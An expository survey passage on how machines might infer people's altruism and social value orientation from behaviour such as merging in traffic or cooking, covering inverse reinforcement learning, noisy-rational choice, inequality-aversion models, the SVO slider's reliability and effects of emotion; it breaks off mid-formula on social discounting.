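# Inferring people's altruism and other social preferences from their behaviour, for machines that work with them

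## The problem: one act, several possible motives

Social preferences are the weights people put on what happens to others compared with what happens to themselves. Economists and psychologists have measured them for decades, mostly by having people divide money in laboratories. More recently, machine-learning researchers have tried to estimate them from other behaviour, such as driving or playing a video game, so that a machine working with a person can take into account how much that person cares about others. These preferences are hard to infer because a camera or game log records only what people do, and one act usually fits several motives.

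A driver on a motorway slows to let another car in from the next lane. She may care about the other driver, who is stuck behind a lorry. She may be afraid that he will pull out anyway and hit her. Or she may be in no hurry and lose nothing by slowing. Whatever her motive, an observer sees her car drop back, a gap open and the other car move into it.

Her motive affects what she does next time. If she cares about him, she should still open a gap when there is no danger and it delays her by a second or two, at least if he gains much more than she loses. If she was frightened, she will yield to a car that drifts over the line but hold her speed when it stays well clear. If she was merely unhurried, she will make room on Sunday afternoon but not on Monday morning. Suppose she was unhurried, but an automated car that saw her yield once treats her as considerate. On Monday morning it plans its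 merge around a gap she doesn't open, and it has to brake hard at the end of the slip road. It is no better for the car to mistake consideration for fear, because it may then start edging towards her to make her yield, which amounts to bullying someone who would have made room anyway.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between kinds of helping. According to *The bright and dark sides of egoism*, people who help for a reward or to relieve their own distress stop when the reward or distress is gone, while people who help out of compassion continue until the other person is all right.

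In *Carrot and stick*, Zimmermann, Schopf and colleagues (2018) modelled a driver's motives as separate terms in a payoff: the perceived value of cooperating, plus the time won or lost multiplied by how pressed for time the driver feels, minus a penalty for risk. They put 39 people in a driving simulator, told them to be fast, and had simulated cars ask them for a gap. Opening a gap delayed the participant by 1 second and saved the other car 11 to 17 seconds. In the plain version of the task, participants accepted 63% of requests when they were running late and 77% when they were on time. In another version, a display showed every driver's record of cooperating, and the simulated drivers treated participants according to their records. Participants accepted 86% of requests in that version, compared with 67% overall in the plain one.

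These were the same people in a session of about three hours, so their regard for strangers in traffic presumably did not change much, but what they lost and gained by yielding did. Computing "altruism" from the acceptance rate would therefore have given a different answer in each condition. The comparison between late and punctual drivers is the weaker of the two, because lateness arose during the drive and was not randomly assigned. Pressing a paddle to answer a request is also easier than judging a gap at speed.

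A driver can yield without concern for the other driver. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) simulates two drivers approaching a merge point, each with a threshold for tolerable risk. The driver with the lower threshold reaches it sooner and brakes, and the other goes ahead. Some traffic research still infers social preferences directly from behaviour. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) sorts the drivers around a merging car into "courteous" and "rude" and calls these social preferences. The labels are a reasonable way to describe traffic, but they go too far as an account of what the drivers want, because the driver in the merging model who brakes to avoid risk would count as courteous.

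### Why the motive matters

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) argue in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that emotion, temperament and affection influence how people treat each other and often conflict with their underlying preferences, so an observer who sees only the behaviour is likely to misread it. They add that the same behaviour can come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. For example, someone who stays late to finish a colleague's work may be generous, may be fond of that colleague in particular, or may want a favour in return.

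They offer this as a premise and do not test it. Their experiments use simulated agents, which have no moods, and their model gives each agent a single fixed attitude towards everyone it meets. What the model does separate is a person's intrinsic reward, meaning what they want for themselves before any concern for others comes in, from their altruism weight, written λ, which is the weight they put on other people's intrinsic rewards. A positive weight is altruistic, zero is selfish and a negative weight is hostile. (Psychologists often express much the same quantity as an angle.)

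The most immediate use of such an estimate is prediction. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, describe how people predict each other by attributing desires and beliefs and working out what a rational person with those desires would do. A prediction based on what someone wants may still hold when circumstances change, whereas one based on habit ("she yielded here yesterday") fails.

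To help someone, a machine also needs to tell whether she is acting for her own enjoyment or for someone else's sake. A cook might spend her whole shift chopping onions for a colleague. A kitchen robot that takes this as evidence that she enjoys chopping onions will bring her more of them. But if she is doing it for her colleague's sake and would much prefer to be at the stove, the robot would help more by taking over the chopping.

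Villin and Dimitrakakis also want machines to judge whether a person's preferences are good for the people around them, and to detect harmful behaviour. A cook who keeps standing in front of the pot could be obstructing a rival or new to the kitchen. Mistakes are most serious here, because the machine would treat a clumsy person as a hostile one.

### The terms of the problem

A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action that represents how much an agent wants it. The driver's reward function might subtract one point for every second she loses and ten thousand for a collision. If she cares about the other driver, it might also add a fraction of a point for every second he saves. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, when a car signals from the slow lane, the driver might brake with probability 0.7 and otherwise hold her speed. Demonstrations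 are the recorded behaviour from which researchers infer preferences, such as an hour of position and speed logs from one stretch of motorway.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works back from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose a man walks home through the park every evening although the road is shorter. An IRL algorithm could explain this with a positive reward for trees or a negative reward for traffic. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every route is then equally good. Ruiz-Serra and Harré note that this surplus of explanations was the first issue IRL researchers addressed, and they classify the methods partly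 by how each one chooses among the candidate reward functions.

The usual model for several people acting together is a Markov game. At each step every agent acts, and the next situation depends only on the present one and their combined actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a small kitchen in the style of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks can pass each other ingredients and block each other's way to the pot. Even this small game has 3,420 possible situations. Each cook's best move depends on what the other is about to do, so an observer has to explain both cooks' behaviour together.

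Many of the games researchers use to study altruism are social dilemmas, in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates. On the motorway, which is also a social dilemma, a driver saves one second by refusing a gap, but every driver is sometimes the one behind the lorry, who loses eleven seconds or more when refused. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Each round, players receive some money and decide how much to put in a common pot, which pays every player a fixed fraction of the total. With four players and a fraction of 0.4, a euro in the pot returns 40 cents to the person who gave it and €1.60 to the whole group.

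A selfish player who understands this gives nothing, at least when everyone knows which round is the last. Real players typically begin well above zero and give less as the rounds go on. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants. They report that, even though the experimenter sets every payoff, researchers still disagree about how much of this giving comes from social preferences and how much from confusion about the rules.

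In the dictator game, one person divides money and the other has no say, so the divider has no retaliation to fear and no future favour to earn. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, use a version in which the divider picks between two preset splits. They argue that even here "a single choice rarely reveals a single motive", because the same split can come from generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference.

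Suppose the chooser takes 3 coins each over 5 for herself and 1 for the other person. She may want the other person to have more, or she may dislike unequal shares. A second choice, between 3 each and 3 for herself with 5 for the other person, can separate these motives. A generous chooser would take the unequal split, while one who dislikes inequality would take the equal one. The traditional game, with a fixed sum to divide, cannot offer this test, because every coin given away up to the halfway point also narrows the gap. Stanley and colleagues instead drew all the payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which yields 625 different pairs of splits.

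### From choices to probabilities

People are not consistent, and a driver who would on the whole rather yield will sometimes fail to. An algorithm that infers preferences therefore needs a rule for how often people do what they most want. The usual one is noisy-rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect from it, now and later. The probability of each action is the exponential of β times its value, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all available actions. The number β sets how closely the person's choices follow value. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the better options become more likely, and in the limit the person always takes the best one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits the rule partly to work by Luce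 in 1959. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) supports it with a formal argument that, among all the ways of choosing that do equally well on average, this one is the most random and so adds no further assumption about how the person decides.

In an invented example, value is measured in seconds and β = 1. Yielding takes 1 second of the driver's time and saves the other driver 11. If she puts a weight of 0.2 on his time, yielding is worth −1 + 0.2 × 11 = 1.2 to her, and under the rule she yields 77% of the time. Suppose the frightened driver cares nothing for him but values avoiding the risk of a crash at 2.2 seconds. Yielding is then worth −1 + 2.2 = 1.2 to her, so she also yields 77% of the time. The unhurried driver neither gains nor loses by slowing, so she yields half the time.

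Suppose an observer gives each explanation a probability of one third and then sees her yield once. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed act under that explanation, then rescales the results, called the posterior probabilities, so that they sum to one. Concern and fear rise to a little under 38% each, and lack of hurry falls to a little under 25%, so the observer has learned very little from one act. After ten acts of yielding in the same circumstances, lack of hurry has fallen below 1%, but concern and fear are still equally probable, and they would remain so however many more times she yielded there. A situation with no risk of a crash helps to separate them, because the frightened driver then yields only 27% of the time and the concerned driver still yields 77% of the time. A single yield there raises the probability of concern from one half to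 74%.

That last figure depends on β. At β = 5, the same act would put the probability of concern above 99%. An observer who overestimates how consistent people are will therefore draw overly confident conclusions from their behaviour, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference. Estimating β from data helps, but choices alone are not enough, because doubling β and halving every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the estimate also needs a calibration case in which the reward is already known.

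The rule also faces deeper objections. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) replaces the usual fixed β with one that varies with how reliable each choice is likely to be, so that people's biases do not distort the inferred reward. Drivers in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) changed their acceleration only at a few key moments and held it steady in between, which is not how someone continuously maximising value would drive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human motivation does not reduce to a utility function, since people also act on reasons and on values such as kindness or fairness. However, the 2022 study of rationality levels found that a noisy-rational model with a well-estimated β approximates many known biases well enough to improve the inference. The rule is probably a workable default, but a wrong model of how people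 choose can lead a machine to misjudge how much they care about others.

### Inferring altruism and building it in

Much research on altruism and machines does not involve inference. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) builds altruism and fairness into the rewards of artificial agents so that they cooperate in social dilemmas. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five strategies for making automated cars courteous. In such work, the designers choose how much weight the machine should give to other people's interests, and they don't need to estimate any person's altruism. A machine that infers a person's altruism has to estimate the weight that person already gives to others' interests.

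The two tasks combine when the machine acts on what it has inferred. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen example, a machine replaces one cook and pursues that cook's inferred intrinsic reward plus λ times the remaining cook's intrinsic reward. The designer can set λ as high as they like, but the remaining cook's intrinsic reward must still be inferred from watching the cooks work. If the algorithm has mistaken a favour to a colleague for something the cook herself enjoys, a larger λ makes the machine give more weight to the wrong goal.

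## How concern for others is defined and measured

The altruism weight λ is much older than the algorithms that try to infer it. In 1966 Jack Sawyer proposed an altruism scale on which a person values an outcome at

own reward + λ × the other person's reward

At λ = 1 she counts the other person's gains as fully as her own. At λ = −1 she cares only about the gap between the two of them, so she is as pleased when the other person loses a euro as when she gains one. (With several other people, the formula also needs a rule for combining their rewards.)

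Psychologists who study social value orientation (SVO) usually write the same idea with an angle, φ:

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other person's reward

φ is the direction in which a person would most like to move on a chart with her own reward on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. At 0° she wants more for herself and doesn't care what the other person gets. At 45° she gives both rewards equal weight. At −45° she wants to be ahead, with more for herself and less for the other person.

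The two notations agree for angles between −90° and 90°. Because cos(φ) is positive there, dividing the second formula by it doesn't change which option is best. The result is own reward + tan(φ) × the other's reward, so λ = tan(φ). An angle of 45° corresponds to λ = 1, and −45° to λ = −1. The driver who put a weight of 0.2 on another driver's time has an angle of about 11°. The angle can also describe some people whom λ cannot. Someone at 90° cares only about the other person, which would require an infinite λ, and someone beyond 90° wants less for herself.

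Converting between the angle and λ notations does matter for the noisy-rational rule, because it changes the size of the differences in utility between options. At 45°, cos(φ) is about 0.71, so β = 1 in the angle notation corresponds to β ≈ 0.71 in the λ notation. Keeping β fixed when switching notation therefore gives slightly different predictions for the same person.

A bigger difficulty is that λ applies to intrinsic rewards, which nobody can observe directly. Laboratory measures use money or points instead and treat a euro as worth the same to the giver and the recipient. But a rich person who cares only moderately about a poor one may still give him money because the poor person needs it more.

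### What a single weight leaves out

Someone with a fixed λ makes the same trade-off whether the other person is richer or poorer than she is, but many people don't. Suppose someone chooses 80 points each over 100 for herself and 40 for the other person. She has given up 20 points so he could have 40 more, so her λ must be at least 0.5. She then chooses 80 points each over 75 for herself and 120 for him. This time she has refused to give up 5 points so he could have 40 more, so her λ can be at most 0.125. No single weight fits both choices, unless one of them was a mistake.

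A dislike of inequality explains both. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed this formula for two people:

own payoff − a × (how far she is behind) − b × (how far she is ahead)

Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (a ≥ b), and that b lies between 0 and 1. At b = 1 she would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, which they find implausible. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, having 100 points against his 40 is worth 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 76 to her, and having 75 against his 120 is worth 75 − 0.5 × 45 = 52.5. Both are worth less to her than the 80 from an equal split.

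Collins, in *Distribution*, rearranges the formula to show the weight on each person's payoff. When the chooser is ahead, she puts b on the other person's payoff and 1 − b on her own. When she is behind, she puts −a on his and 1 + a on her own. Dividing the weight on his payoff by the weight on hers gives λ = b/(1 − b) when she is ahead and λ = −a/(1 + a) when she is behind. For this chooser, those are 0.67 and −0.33. Her preferences are the same throughout, but an observer would call her altruistic after seeing her only when she was ahead, and hostile after seeing her only when she was behind. Fehr and Schmidt's formula also excludes people who enjoy being ahead, whom a machine would need to include to recognise hostility. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments in question.

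In 2002 Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, challenged the emphasis on inequality. Their participants cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest ones, than about reducing differences. One way to write such a preference is

(1 − γ) × own payoff + γ × [δ × the lower payoff + (1 − δ) × the total]

Here γ is how much she cares about the group, and δ is how much of that concern goes to whoever has least. If both are 0.5, an equal split of 80 each scores 100, which beats the 95 she gets from an option that gives her 100 and him 40. An option that gives her 75 and him 120 scores 105, so she takes it, whereas the person who dislikes inequality would refuse it. With γ still at 0.5 but δ above 0.75, she would refuse it too, because the lower payoff falls from 80 to 75. A single refusal therefore can't distinguish a dislike of inequality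 from a strong concern for the worst off.

Charness and Rabin also found that people became less willing to make sacrifices for those who were unwilling to make any themselves, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour. None of the formulas above allows for this, because the weight depends only on the payoffs and not on how the other person has behaved.

Giving also depends on what it costs. James Andreoni and John Miller studied this in 2002 by varying how much a token was worth to the person who kept it and to the person who received it. They described preferences with a formula that economists also use for consumer goods:

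[w × own payoff^r + (1 − w) × other's payoff^r]^(1/r)

At r = 1 this is a weighted sum, with λ = (1 − w)/w. As r falls, she cares more about keeping the payoffs in balance, and in the extreme she makes them equal. Suppose she has 100 tokens, each worth one point if she keeps it and three points to the other person if she gives it away. Someone with a fixed λ gives away everything if λ is above one third and nothing if it is below. Someone who wants equal payoffs gives 25 tokens, which leaves 75 points each. If a token were worth only one point to the other person, she would give 50. She therefore gives fewer tokens when each one is worth more to the other person, and an observer who judged her generosity by the number of tokens would think she had become less generous.

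A single weight is still a reasonable first approximation when payoffs stay within a narrow range. It is risky when a machine learns the weight while a person is better off than those around her and then uses it to predict what she will do when she is worse off.

### From six choices to an angle

Games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to cooperate, measure social preferences poorly, because a player may refuse to cooperate either because she doesn't care about the other player or because she expects him to refuse. The standard measures of social value orientation (SVO) avoid this problem by using variants of the dictator game, in which the respondent alone decides how many points she and a stranger receive.

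According to UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, the ring measure tells altruistic, cooperative, individualistic and competitive people apart using 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points on a circle of possible payoffs to oneself and another person. Adding up the chosen payoffs gives an arrow whose direction is the person's angle and whose length shows how consistent the choices were. The triple dominance measure is shorter, with nine questions, and yields only a category. Each question offers a prosocial option (for example, 480 points for each person), an individualistic one (540 for oneself and 280 for the other) and a competitive one (480 for oneself and 80 for the other). Anyone who picks the same type of option at least six times is assigned to that category, and everyone else is unclassified.

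*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider measure, which is now widely used. It starts from four divisions of points: 50 for oneself and 100 for the other (altruistic), 85 each (prosocial), 100 and 50 (individualistic), and 85 and 15 (competitive). On a chart, these divisions lie on a circle centred on (50, 50), at 90°, 45°, 0° and −45°. Six straight lines connect them, and each line is one question. The respondent marks the division she likes best on the line, choosing from nine options in the paper version.

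The table gives the answers of an invented respondent, with her own points first and the other person's second.

| Line between | One end | Other end | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial and competitive | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 85 |
| Competitive and individualistic | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| Altruistic and prosocial | 50 / 100 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| Altruistic and competitive | 50 / 100 | 85 / 15 | 68 / 58 |
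| Individualistic and altruistic | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 88 / 63 |
| Individualistic and prosocial | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 93 / 68 |

She keeps 519 points in all and gives 409, so the means are 86.5 for herself and 68.2 for the other person. The formula subtracts 50 from each mean, because the circle is centred on (50, 50):

angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50)) = arctan(18.2 / 36.5) ≈ 26.5°

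Murphy and colleagues class people as altruistic if their angle is above 57.15°, prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15°, individualistic from −12.04° to 22.45°, and competitive below −12.04°, so this respondent is only just prosocial. If she had moved two options towards herself on the line between altruistic and competitive, choosing 76 / 36 instead of 68 / 58, her angle would have been 21.0° and she would have counted as an individualist. Murphy and colleagues advise against using the categories for research when the angle is available.

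The cut-offs are midpoints between the scores of ideal respondents. A perfect individualist can score up to 7.82°, depending on what she chooses on the line where her own payoff is always 85. Someone who always maximises the total payoff scores at least 37.09°. The cut-off between them is the midpoint, 22.45°.

No fixed λ explains the respondent's answers unless some of them were mistakes, so her λ cannot be taken to be 0.5, the tangent of 26.5°. On a straight line, someone with a fixed λ always prefers one of the two ends, unless she is exactly indifferent, and the respondent stopped partway along three of the lines. Across the six lines, every fixed λ between 0 and about 0.41 produces the same score, 7.82°, and every λ between about 0.43 and 1 produces 37.09°. The score therefore cannot distinguish a person who values a stranger's euro at 5 cents from one who values it at 40 cents. In Murphy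 and colleagues' data 7.82° was the most common score, and later studies also found two peaks, one near 8° or 10° and the other near 35°. People may fall into two groups, but the design of the questions would produce such peaks even if they did not.

The angle also does not separate the motives behind prosocial choices. Someone who always minimises the difference between the payoffs scores 37.48°, almost the same as many people who maximise the total. Murphy and colleagues therefore added nine optional questions in which the equal split is somewhere in the middle of the range of options and the largest total is usually at one end. Of the 79 people who had answered prosocially throughout, about half made choices closer to equality and the rest made choices closer to the largest total.

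The slider checks for contradictory answers, but almost anyone who completes it gets an angle. That angle is evidence of a lasting preference only if the same person gets a similar one next time. When Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the slider to language models in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, the scores shifted with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

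### How stable the scores are

Murphy and colleagues tested 46 students with the slider twice, a week apart, and found a correlation of 0.915 between the two sets of angles, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for the ring measure in the same study was only 0.599. Later results for the slider are lower. Höglinger and Wehrli retested 872 online workers after a week and found a correlation of 0.79, which is probably a better guide because the sample was larger.

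de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, followed 495 people from a representative Dutch panel, who answered the slider monthly for six months. The correlation between any two months was at least 0.66. Among the 230 people who took part every time, the intra-class correlation was 0.78, meaning that 78% of the variation in scores came from differences between people and the rest from changes within the same person. This figure depends partly on whom the researchers kept in. They had excluded about 14% of responses as inconsistent, and when they applied a stricter standard, which left only 103 people, the intra-class correlation rose to 0.90.

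The Dutch participants divided imaginary points. A study of Argentine students, cited by de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.75 between measurements one week apart when no money was at stake, but only 0.35 when it was. This would be a serious problem if it held up, because a preference that appears only when giving is free is of little use for predicting behaviour. But the paid group had only 62 people, and a larger study with real money found much more stability.

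*Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-year panel that began in 2015 with 1,009 American online workers, who were paid according to one of their choices, drawn at random. People's ranks on the SVO Slider in the first round correlated with their later ranks at 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four, when 397 people remained. The two-year correlations were 0.45 for a dictator game and 0.33 for a prisoner's dilemma. Personality questionnaires are somewhat more stable. Another study that Frei and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.68 over four years for agreeableness.

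A correlation of 0.58 could mean that people's preferences changed or that the slider measures them imprecisely. Höglinger and Wehrli's one-week correlation of 0.79, from the first two rounds of the same panel, helps separate these explanations. If nobody's real preferences change within a week, the shortfall from 1 is measurement error. Dividing 0.58 by 0.79 to correct for that error gives a correlation of roughly 0.7 between people's underlying preferences four years apart. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the slider measures something fairly stable.

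Frei and colleagues also looked at each line separately. Over four years, answers on the line between altruistic and competitive correlated at 0.55, compared with 0.24 between altruistic and prosocial and 0.31 between individualistic and competitive. They conclude that whether people consider others at all is stable, while how far they go depends more on the situation. This is plausible, but part of the difference may arise because almost everyone in the Dutch study chose the same end of the line between individualistic and competitive. When answers vary so little, small errors are enough to change how people rank and lower the correlation.

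### Where the measures disagree

If the slider and the triple dominance measure capture the same preference, they should usually put a person in the same category. In *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) compared them using 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions. Among the 6,672 whom the triple dominance measure could classify, the two measures agreed 69.6% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, this is 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues estimate that even two measures of the same preference could be expected to agree at most about 80% of the time, because each measure's results vary on retesting.

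The two measures disagree most clearly about competitive people. Of the 913 people the triple dominance measure classified as competitive, the slider classified only 166 as competitive, 532 as individualistic and 215 as prosocial. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the options each measure offers. Every triple dominance question has separate competitive and individualistic options, but on four of the slider's six lines, competitive and individualistic people have no reason to answer differently. On the line between individualistic and prosocial, for example, both want 100 for themselves and 50 for the other person, since that gives them the highest payoff and the biggest lead.

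The two measures also have different cut-offs. The triple dominance measure classes someone with a fixed λ as competitive below about −0.3, while the slider does so below about −0.43, so someone at −0.35 is competitive on the first and individualistic on the second. The prosocial cut-offs also differ, at about 0.3 for the triple dominance measure and 0.42 for the slider, but this can't explain most of the disagreement over who is prosocial and who is individualistic. It would only make people prosocial on the triple dominance measure and individualistic on the slider. In Liu and colleagues' data, 647 people fit that pattern, but 606 showed the reverse. Inconsistent answers are a more likely cause.

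The triple dominance measure classes more people as competitive than the slider does, and there is evidence that this is not an artefact. Liu and colleagues asked participants how many people out of 100 would return a lost wallet containing 200 dollars. Those the measure classed as competitive guessed 32 on average, compared with 37 for individualists and 41 for prosocial people. They were also the least likely to leave a stranger a choice, for instance by taking one of three identical caps rather than the only one in a different colour. The slider seems to miss many people with mildly hostile preferences, which makes it a poor check on an algorithm for detecting hostility.

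### Generosity outside the laboratory

Slider scores weakly predict what people do in other games. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider and then play a prisoner's dilemma once with a stranger for a chance at real money. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, so the angle accounts for about 6% of the variation in who cooperated. Some of the remaining variation must come from what the players expected of each other, which the slider is designed not to measure.

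The link to everyday helping is also weak. Höglinger and Wehrli found only a slight correlation between slider scores and people's reports of their own helpful acts. In a 2019 review of earlier studies, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found an average correlation of 0.14 between laboratory games of this kind and behaviour outside the laboratory, and they called the results worrying.

Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, reply that most of these studies compare one decision in a game with one kind of helping. Someone may not give blood because she is anaemic, for example, but the effects of such unrelated circumstances should partly cancel out when researchers combine many acts.

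Haesevoets and colleagues tested this on 178 Belgian psychology students. The students completed the slider and played eight versions each of a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons dilemma, in which players decide how much to take from a shared pool. They also answered twelve sets of questions about giving blood, volunteering, donating, commuting, protecting the environment and similar behaviour. The average correlation between a single prisoner's dilemma and a single type of helping was 0.11. It rose to 0.17 when all eight versions were combined, and to 0.28 when the types of helping were combined as well. The slider, which already combines six choices, had an average correlation of 0.20 with a single type of helping and a correlation of 0.35 with all the types combined.

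Poor measurement therefore explains only part of the weakness. Combining the eight versions of the commons dilemma hardly raised its correlation with overall helping, which was still only 0.12. A correlation of 0.35 leaves nearly nine tenths of the variation in helping unexplained. The students also described their own behaviour or said what they would do, so some of the agreement may reflect how they like to see themselves. The slider correlated at 0.35 with civic participation but at only 0.03 with the number of ways students said they had donated in the past year, which is surprising for a measure that consists of giving points away.

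### An imperfect yardstick

SVO scores are the best available check on social preferences inferred from driving or gameplay, but measurement error in the scores limits what the check can show. If the slider's reliability is 0.79, even perfect estimates of every driver's orientation would correlate with slider scores at only about 0.89, the square root of 0.79. An algorithm that sorted people into the three main categories and matched the slider 70% of the time would do about as well as the triple dominance measure.

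A much lower correlation would be harder to interpret. The algorithm might have mistaken fear or lack of hurry for concern. Or the driver may weigh other people's interests differently when someone cuts in front of her than when she uses the slider to share points with an anonymous stranger, with time to think and nothing to fear. Agreement with the slider is useful evidence, but a machine that will share the road with her also needs to be tested on whether its estimate predicts when she yields in situations not used to make the estimate.

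## Separating preference from emotion, affection, social pressure and error

Drivers and cooks rarely choose in conditions as calm and anonymous as those of the slider task. They may be angry, fond of the person next to them, watched, indebted to someone or in a hurry, and any of these can change how much they help. An algorithm that doesn't account for these influences will wrongly attribute their effects to altruism or hostility.

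### Emotion

Klimecki, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, showed 50 people 44 short videos. Half showed someone suffering, such as a helpless child in an orphanage, and half showed everyday scenes, such as two people talking. After each video, participants decided how much of a small sum to give the person they had just watched. They gave 71% after the videos of suffering and 31% after the everyday ones. Participants whose empathy was more strongly raised by the videos of suffering, compared with the everyday ones, also increased their giving more. The increase in empathy accounted for 41% of the variation in the increase in giving. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about their general empathy did not predict how much they gave.

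The child in the orphanage also needs the money more than the two people chatting do. Someone with a fixed concern for others' welfare would give her more for that reason alone, so emotion may not explain the whole difference.

Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, kept the recipient's need constant. They gave 474 people €10 each and let them either keep €8 or split the money equally with an anonymous recipient. Before choosing, about half wrote three sentences imagining the recipient's feelings, and the rest wrote about the previous day's weather. In the empathy group 37% split equally, compared with 31% in the weather group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the empathy task had only raised reported empathy from 2.2 to 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The choice could also miss changes in altruism. Splitting equally costs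 €3 and gives the other person €3, so someone with a fixed λ does it only if λ is at least 1, and a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 would hardly have shown. The two experiments are compatible if strong feeling for a visible sufferer raises giving a lot and mild sympathy for a stranger raises it a little.

The effects of anger have been harder to establish. In Drouvelis and Grosskopf (2015), *The Effects of Induced Emotions on Pro-Social Behaviour*, 330 people watched a film clip, either of a bully harassing a boy or of Mr Bean dancing in the street, and then played a public goods game in groups of three. Afterwards, 210 of them could also pay one unit to deduct three from another member of their group. The angry participants contributed less than the happy ones and punished a given shortfall in contributions more harshly. Nobody watched a neutral clip, so either anger or happiness could explain the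 difference in contributions. The evidence that anger affected punishment is stronger, because the happy participants punished much as people had in an earlier British experiment without films.

*The effects of induced emotions on punishment and reward* (2026) again finds harsher punishment in a negative mood but no change in rewards. If a bad mood simply lowered λ, people should also have become less willing to pay to reward each other. In *Induced Negative Mood Increases Dictator Game Giving*, Pérez-Dueñas, Rivas and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 63 people to look at pleasant or unpleasant pictures, and found that the unpleasant ones increased giving. "Negative mood" covers both anger at watching a bully and sadness at seeing distressing photographs, so a machine that detected only that a person was upset would have no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower its estimate.

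Fear can hide the difference between selfish and prosocial people. In *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*, Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2021) frightened some participants with a simulated job interview, angered others with unfair criticism of an essay and gave the rest a text to read. Everyone then played a set of economic games and, two weeks later, completed a measure of social value orientation. On a combined score for cooperation, selfish participants were 0.56 points below prosocial ones in the control group, 1.17 below in the anger group and 0.07 below in the fear group. Chierchia and colleagues suggest that frightened selfish people cooperate to gain protection. Among selfish participants, though, the fear and anger groups differed reliably from each other but not from the control group. If the pattern is real, an observer who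 saw people only when they were under threat could mistake selfish people for prosocial ones.

Guilt usually concerns one particular person, and an experiment can show this by adding a third person. In *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior*, participants first do a task designed to make them feel guilty towards a partner, then divide tickets among themselves, the partner and the third person. General generosity should benefit both other people, but guilt should benefit only the partner. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues reported in 2011 that guilty people gave their victims more by giving third parties less, not by keeping less for themselves. An observer who saw only the guilty person and the victim would have recorded an increase in altruism.

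### Affection and dislike

People can also feel anger or sympathy towards a particular partner. In *The effect of partner-directed emotion in social exchange decision-making*, Eimontaite, Nicolle and colleagues (2013) had participants exchange essays with three fictitious partners. One partner's essay described a young person coping with cancer, another partner called the participant's own essay "the stupidest thing I have ever read", and the third was neutral. In the games afterwards, the 29 participants who had believed the partners were real betrayed the insulting partner most often and the one who had written about cancer least often. In the prisoner's dilemma, anger increased betrayal almost only among people who had done poorly on a test of self-control. The sample is small, but the same people played the same games in a single session, and only their feelings about the partner changed.

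Affection lasts longer than an insult and produces larger differences. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, asked people how much money they would forgo to give $75 to someone else. The amount fell with social distance along a curve that *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* writes as

amount forgone = V₀ / (1 + k × N)

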